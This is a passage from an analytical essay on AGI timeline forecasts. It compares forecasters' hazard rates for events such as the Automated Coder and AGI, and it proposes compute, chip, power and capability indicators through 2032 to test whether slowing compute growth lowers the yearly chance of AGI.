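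Lifland added part of that tail himself. With his inputs, the model put the 90% date in 2062, and he moved it to 2085. He also moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His percentiles show that the hazard rate is much lower on average after 2032 than before, but not when it falls.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's co-author, puts less probability on very late dates than Lifland does. In December 2025 his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and he gave a 6% chance that AGI would not have arrived by 2050. Since the Automated Coder should come before AGI, his forecast implies an average hazard rate for it of about 16% a year until the median and still at least 10% a year over the following two decades.

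Both men then moved their medians earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, mostly because the time horizon METR measures was doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. Their medians for their version of AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

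One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by mid-2028 and 50% by early 2031. The implied hazard rate rises from about 12% a year before mid-2028 to about 14% a year between then and early 2031. The commenter partly withdrew these figures after thinking more carefully, which suggests that people may not hold such numbers firmly.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive that don't depend on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the amount above 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The amount above 1x must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or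 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

On that path the Automated Coder arrives before compute growth has slowed much, so the end of the scaling window hardly affects the date. It has more effect if today's uplift is lower than Kokotajlo thinks. His rough lower bound, from a METR study, is 1.04x. Starting from 1.04x, it takes almost nine doublings to reach the Automated Coder, which delays it to spring 2030 even if every doubling still takes five months. Compute would probably be growing more slowly by then, so the later doublings would take longer. Slower compute growth therefore pushes back the later half of a forecast's dates but barely changes its median.

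The AI Futures Project gave the same explanation when a reader asked about its December model, but also attributed part of the effect to the general structure of the distribution.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributes. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single input to the December model, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters who average over different values of that input would get a long right tail even if compute kept growing at its present rate. Partly because of this sensitivity, the August update gives most weight to uplift, since people disagree less about what level of uplift an Automated Coder requires.

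Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, published the most useful figures for testing the argument, because his percentiles fall close to the expected slowdown. With his inputs, the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His adjusted figures imply a hazard rate of 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year for the next five years, compared with about 30% and just under 20% in the unadjusted model.

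The unadjusted fall of a third is closer to a gradual decline than a sudden drop. Halstead's adjustment makes the fall steeper, but he made it for reasons such as unmodelled bottlenecks, not because he expected less compute. The group's input data also dated from December, and he had since become more optimistic about AI investment.

All three forecasters assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Allowing for pauses or regulation would lower the early peak by moving probability out of the late 2020s.

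### Panels with a later peak

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May survey, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median forecasts give a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

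The institute's definition is more demanding than most. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The panel must then notice and agree that a system qualifies, which adds some delay.

Multiplying the experts' probability for each date by 80% gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by the end of 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The next table compares the resulting hazard rates with the others.

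| Forecast | Event | Earlier period | Hazard rate | Later period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | To end of 2029 | 14.5% | 2030 to 2035 | 10.9% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | To January 2030 | 24% | 2030 to 2034 | 13% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid-2027 to mid-2032 | 11% | Mid-2032 to 2085 | 3% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | To end of 2039 | 1.6% | 2040 to 2050 | 2.6% |

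The expert panel's hazard rate rises, and stays near 2.7% until 2065. Its yearly probability also peaks in the 2040s. The earliest percentile reported for the panel is 2039, so its forecast could hide a small peak before then. But if the hazard rate until 2030 were three times as high as in the rest of the 2030s, roughly as expected if progress stalls, the rates would be 2.9% and 1.0%, followed by a rise to 2.6% in the 2040s. To fit the argument, the panel would have to expect two peaks, and someone would have to explain why AGI becomes easier to reach in the 2040s.

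However, a late single peak is consistent with the premises. In the earlier example, the forecaster whose bell curve centred on 8 OOMs also found 2041 the most likely year, despite expecting growth to stall after 2030. The panel may think AGI is very far away. The percentiles also combine different people's answers, so some members could have sharp early peaks that disappear when the institute takes the median at each point.

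The panel's answers about nearer events suggest that it expects progress to slow early. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours only by 2030. If the two answers are consistent, the doubling time would rise to almost three years from 2027 onwards, well before compute growth slows that much in most estimates. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes during the survey, with more than seven months of 2026 left, so the experts may have been too pessimistic about the pace of improvement. They may equally have answered each question without checking it against the other.

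Sentinel, another forecasting group, asked its members when there would be an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, with 2031 in the middle. One member's 10th percentile fell in 2027, and another's 90th was "never". A single forecast pooled from these views would have a long right tail even if every member expected a constant hazard rate, because it would combine optimists and pessimists. A long tail in a pooled forecast is therefore weak evidence for an effect of compute.

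It is hard to infer the shape from older and more general forecasts. The AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of two prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, but a distribution with that median may or may not have a cliff after 2030. The group also cited a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. Its median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, though those events ought to be close together. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year at a given probability, so a hazard rate calculated from them would depend partly on the wording of the question.

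## Observations up to 2032 that would support or refute the argument

Whether AGI arrives before 2030 is a poor test of the argument, because anyone who extends current trends also expects a fair chance that it will. In the worked example with probability spread evenly over 12 OOMs, the forecaster gives AGI a 36% chance of arriving before 2031, whether she expects growth to stall afterwards or continue uninterrupted, so neither its arrival nor its absence by then would favour either view.

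The claim that the yearly chance of AGI falls also depends on compute growth slowing. If compute is still tripling every year in 2032, premise 3 is false and the claim remains untested. It can be tested only if compute growth has slowed and AGI has not arrived.

Even after a slowdown, waiting for AGI itself is a slow way to test forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year after the slowdown, and another thinks the chance is 12%. Each year without AGI favours the lower figure by 0.95 / 0.88, or about 1.08 to 1. Five such years favour it by only about 1.5 to 1, and reaching 10 to 1 takes about thirty. Forecasters therefore have to watch quantities that change every year.

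### Indicators for each premise

The predictions below assume that growth tapers and that AGI has not arrived. They combine forecasts from 80,000 Hours, Europe 2031 and Dylan Patel, and the 2032 figures are rough extrapolations. Index points refer to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Indicator | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | Reading that would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the largest training run (premises 2 and 3) | 3x to 4x | 2x to 3x | 1.5x to 2x | Below 2x in 2028, or 3x or more in 2032 |
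| Yearly growth of the world's compute stock (premise 3) | About 2.1x | 1.5x to 1.7x | 1.2x to 1.5x | 2.5x or more in 2032 |
| Capital spending against AI revenue (premise 3) | Spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion, several times revenue | Spending grows less than 1.5x a year | Spending grows no faster than revenue | Revenue near $10 trillion a year without AGI, and spending still doubling |
| EUV machines delivered in the year (premise 3) | 80 to 90 | About 100 | 100 to 120 | Several hundred a year, or mass production of advanced AI chips without them |
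| New power for AI data centres in the year (premise 3) | About 70 GW | 100 GW or less | 75 to 100 GW | 300 GW or more |
| Index points gained per OOM of training compute (premises 1 and 4) | About 20 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 | Below 10 while compute still grows 3x, or near 80 once it has slowed |
| AI's contribution to AI research, judged by yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency (premise 4) | About 3x | 2x to 3x | 1.5x to 2x | Still 3x or more in 2032, with slow growth in staff and compute |

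Growth in the largest training run's compute should start to slow before growth in the world's chip supply does. Epoch AI expects the length of training runs to grow 10–20% a year through 2030, down from 26–50%. If run length grows 1.15x a year instead of 1.4x, training compute grows about 4.1x a year instead of 5x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projects that if trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will have 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. A much smaller leading system would suggest that the period of rapid compute growth had ended early, which would make the argument's date wrong but would not refute its logic.

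Revenue is the hardest row to interpret. If AI systems earned close to $10 trillion a year but still could not do most jobs, companies could pay for further growth without AGI, and the exception in premise 3 would undermine the premise.

Orders for EUV machines and power plants would provide the earliest evidence, because companies must place them years ahead. For compute to triple in a year while chips improve 1.3x, chipmakers must produce 2.3 times as many AI chips. Once AI's share of chip production can rise no further, they also need 2.3 times as many EUV machines. Europe 2031 projects about 700 machines in 2031, so chipmakers would need about 900 more in one year, which is nine years of ASML's planned output. Tripling compute in 2031 from 300 GW would also take about 400 GW of new power, not far below the average output of all American power plants. If ASML and power plant builders are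 not expanding on that scale by 2029, tripling in 2031 is close to impossible.

Other estimates put the limits much higher. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt found in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled people make more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute unlikely by 2034. A stock of AI chips that tripled every year until the end of 2034 would deliver less than 10³⁴ FLOP in total, even running at full speed. This limit therefore doesn't rule out the growth that must end according to the argument.

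The sixth row measures gains against training compute rather than effective compute, which includes algorithmic efficiency. Researchers infer that efficiency from performance, so using it to explain performance would be circular. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute has grown 5x a year, or 0.70 OOMs, over the longer period since 2020. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 20 points per OOM.

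If efficiency improves 3x a year as well, effective compute grows 1.18 OOMs and each of those brings about 12 points. Three outcomes then follow for a year in which training compute grows only 1.5x:

- If algorithmic efficiency also slows to 1.5x, as premise 4 implies, the index gains about 4 points.
- If efficiency keeps improving 3x, it gains about 8.
- If progress does not depend on compute, it still gains about 14.

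The index should be enough to distinguish a gain of 4 points a year from a gain of 14. Distinguishing 4 from 8 is harder, because new training methods can change the rate by more than 4 points a year. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year, less than half the rate of the frontier.

### Four patterns that would settle most of it

**Compute keeps growing 3x a year past 2031.** This would refute premise 3, so slowing compute growth would no longer be a reason to expect the chance of AGI to fall. By the end of 2031, the world's stock of compute would also reach roughly the size at which Erdil expects AI to begin to matter more than human work. If AGI still had not arrived, it might need something other than compute.

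**Compute slows but capabilities do not.** This would mean that the limits on compute were real but progress no longer depended on compute growth, either because AI had taken over much of the research or because researchers had found better methods with the hardware they had. A forecaster should not lower her hazard rate in this case. However, slower compute growth may take a few years to affect capabilities, so a slowdown in 2029 with no visible effect in 2030 would prove very little. If there were still no effect in 2032, that would be serious evidence against the argument.

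The argument predicts that AI progress will slow when compute growth does, but seeing both slow together would not rule out other causes. Companies might have exhausted the easy gains just as the money ran short. A comparison between companies would be more convincing. If the argument is right, a developer whose compute kept growing 3x a year while its rivals' growth fell to 1.5x should pull steadily ahead of them.

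A rough version of this comparison already exists. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber skills. If effective compute grows 12x a year, that lag is equivalent to about a 4x difference, much less than the 14-fold gap between the two sites. Developers who fall behind on compute may therefore not fall behind proportionally on capability, though the comparison is loose because Z.ai may train elsewhere and followers can copy what leaders have worked out.

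**Capabilities slow while compute still grows.** Premise 1 would fail, and the chance of AGI would drop before the window closed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a mild version of this in August 2025. Scaling up reinforcement learning had seemed like it might bring an eight-hour time horizon by then, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, despite several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. The paper concludes that AGI before 2029 is substantially less likely than it had seemed. Progress then sped up in 2026, so a year of disappointing results is not enough to establish the pattern.

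A lasting slowdown could come from the way developers train models on long tasks. Steve Newman, a software developer who writes about AI, argues in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that a model learns roughly one bit from each attempt at a task, which is whether it succeeded or failed. That is workable when tasks take minutes, but it would be a very slow way to learn from month-long projects, however many chips a company owned.

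This last pattern would soon turn into the previous one, because investors disappointed by AI revenue would cut their spending on compute. Someone looking back from 2032 would see that both had slowed, and would need to know which slowed first to tell which caused the other.

### What one reading can change

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 considers three hypotheses. She gives 25% to a stall, in which compute growth drops sharply around 2029 or 2030 and the hazard rate drops with it. She gives 50% to a taper, in which compute growth slows gradually, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes, and the hazard rate declines gradually too. She gives the other 25% to the hypothesis that the hazard rate has no link to compute and stays at 10% a year whatever happens to compute growth.

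At the end of 2029 she learns that the world's compute stock grew less than 2x that year. She thinks this had an 80% chance under a stall, because the stall might still have been a year away. Under a taper she gives it 50%, since the forecasts for 2029 lie between 1.8x and 2.0x. The hypothesis of no link doesn't imply anything about compute, so there she uses 60%, the average of the other two figures weighted by the probabilities of their hypotheses.

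| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the reading | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 25% | 80% | 20% | 33% |
| Taper | 50% | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| No link to compute | 25% | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% | 100% |

To get the last column, she divides each product by the total of 60%. The reading makes a stall more likely but does not change her belief that compute is irrelevant. With the worked example's 2032 hazard rates of 4.8% for the stall and 8.1% for the taper, her overall rate for that year falls from 7.8% to 7.5%. The change is small because her earlier estimate already allowed for slower compute growth.

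Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips would separate a stall from a taper more clearly than growth in the total stock. If spending on chips had levelled off in 2029, the stock would still have grown about 1.7x, but the computing power of newly sold chips would have grown only 1.3x, compared with about 1.7x under the taper. Suppose she learns that the computing power of new sales grew less than 1.5x, which she considers 70% likely under a stall and 15% likely under a taper. Her probability of a stall then rises to 53% and her probability of a taper falls to 23%, while the hypothesis of no link stays at 25%.

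The speed of improvement after the slowdown can change her belief that compute is irrelevant. Starting from the table's last column, suppose the capability index gains at least 10 points in 2031. She had given this a 15% chance under a stall, 30% under a taper and 80% if compute is irrelevant. Her probability that compute is irrelevant more than doubles, to 53%. If the index gains less than 10 points, that probability falls to 8%, and stall and taper end up at 45% and 47%. These inputs are invented, and another forecaster could choose others, but no chip count can confirm or refute the hypothesis that compute is irrelevant as long as the forecaster has no special view about compute under that hypothesis.

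### Newman's list from January 2025

Newman (2025) tried to name such observations before any of the three 2025 versions of the argument appeared. *Are we on the brink of AGI?* describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and lists indicators the public would see on the fast one. Newman also posted the list on LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

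| What Newman expected on the fast path | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Another major advance in reasoning, possibly with superhuman scores on FrontierMath | Met. A model saturated the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| A larger model that is better at many things at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | Met a few months late, by Anthropic's Mythos |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Met |
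| Widespread use of AI agents in open environments | Met for software in early 2026, open elsewhere |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Met for programming and AI research |
| Reasoning methods extend to tasks without clear answers | Partly met |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Open |
| Adoption well beyond enthusiasts | Open |
| One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, ideally including continuous learning | Not met for continuous learning |

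In his fast scenario, agents disappointed in 2025 and succeeded in 2026, and both happened. Of the entries still open, reliability is the easiest to judge, since the best models' 80% time horizon is still far shorter than their 50% horizon. Some adoption figures are rising very quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, though only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

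Newman's split between neatly packaged and messy work has held up well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of some software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and would take people years or even decades. At 90% reliability, the author expects AI to handle tasks that take people more like hours or days. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review for 80,000 Hours, lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions. The best attempts Wiblin found to measure the gap include simulated vending machines and a real café run by AI.

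Newman was testing how near AGI is, and only his indicator on spending concerns the inputs that the argument expects to run short. A forecaster who takes his results as a sign that AGI is close should move probability into the next few orders of magnitude, which raises her chance of AGI before 2031. But the results give her no reason to change her view of how steeply the chance falls when growth slows.

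### Why the readings may be disputed

Forecasters may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. AGI by Newman's definition could come years after AGI by Todd's, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* says the Turing test is defunct and has no agreed replacement. If one group declares AGI in 2029 and another denies it until 2036, each can claim its forecast was right. The argument needs a separate test for each definition, fixed in advance.

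Choosing a specific feat instead is difficult. In the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Kokotajlo asked Thane Ruthenis, who doubts that language models lead to AGI, what achievement would change his mind. Ruthenis proposed inventing a new field of science, but others objected that this would come too late to be useful. He later suggested an AI that solves harder research problems the longer it works, with little extra supervision, but said that results on mathematics benchmarks would not count. 80,000 Hours has since described an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems that took the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking. Under the terms Ruthenis set in 2025, someone could still reasonably deny that this solution settles the question. He also noted that his view could be disproved quickly if AI agents began to replace skilled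 workers, but confirmed only gradually as they failed to do so year after year.

Companies also keep their training compute secret. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, although a run five times larger would have been expected by then if growth had stayed on trend. Either growth had paused or some company had trained a larger model without disclosing it, and outsiders could not easily tell which. Data centres are easier to observe, and Epoch AI's survey now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But a site's size shows only how large a run could be, because a company may split the site between experiments, customers and several models.

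Public figures on computing power also change unevenly. Colossus 2 now has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and on Cottier's projection the record could stay flat for a year without any stall. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, while Nvidia was between chip generations. Growth rates also depend on the measure and period. Epoch AI has reported that total capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, that it tripled in 2025, and that quarterly additions have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. All three can be right, so a bet on "3x growth" in 2031 should specify which one it uses.

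Saturated benchmarks can look like a slowdown in capabilities, since scores stop rising when a model has answered nearly everything. Epoch AI has responded with a set of 50 unsolved mathematics problems, of which AI had solved six by September 2026. One commenter on Newman's list suggested tracking tests on which scores have barely moved from zero, because they leave the most room to show progress. The AI Futures Project has turned to coding uplift, which avoids the ceiling on time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) concedes that a time horizon is easier to measure. Coding uplift also overstates how much research speeds up. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, making the other half ten times faster raises their output by only about 80%. Newman doubted that people outside the leading companies would be able to see how much AI was speeding up AI research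 at all.

A slowdown caused by policy would be the most misleading observation, because compute growth and AI progress could both slow without any shortage of money, chips or power. Epoch AI groups tight regulation with a change in investors' mood as failures of social coordination, but the two have very different implications for the argument. Premise 3 predicts that investors will withdraw if training becomes too expensive, but not that governments will cap the size of training runs.

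Chip supply helps to distinguish a slowdown caused by regulation from one caused by physical limits. If a rule limits training while factories keep running at full capacity and chips stay cheap, training has not reached the physical limits. If chips are already scarce and expensive when the rule takes effect, the slowdown probably has both causes. A rule that limits chip production would make the two causes almost impossible to tell apart.

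A temporary pause would be more useful. If the argument is right, capabilities should jump back towards the old trend after training resumes, because new chips would keep arriving during the pause. If capabilities instead continued from where they had stopped, at the old yearly pace, researchers' time would seem more important than accumulated compute. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 could be a small test of this, if the company reports how long it lasted and how much compute the next model used.
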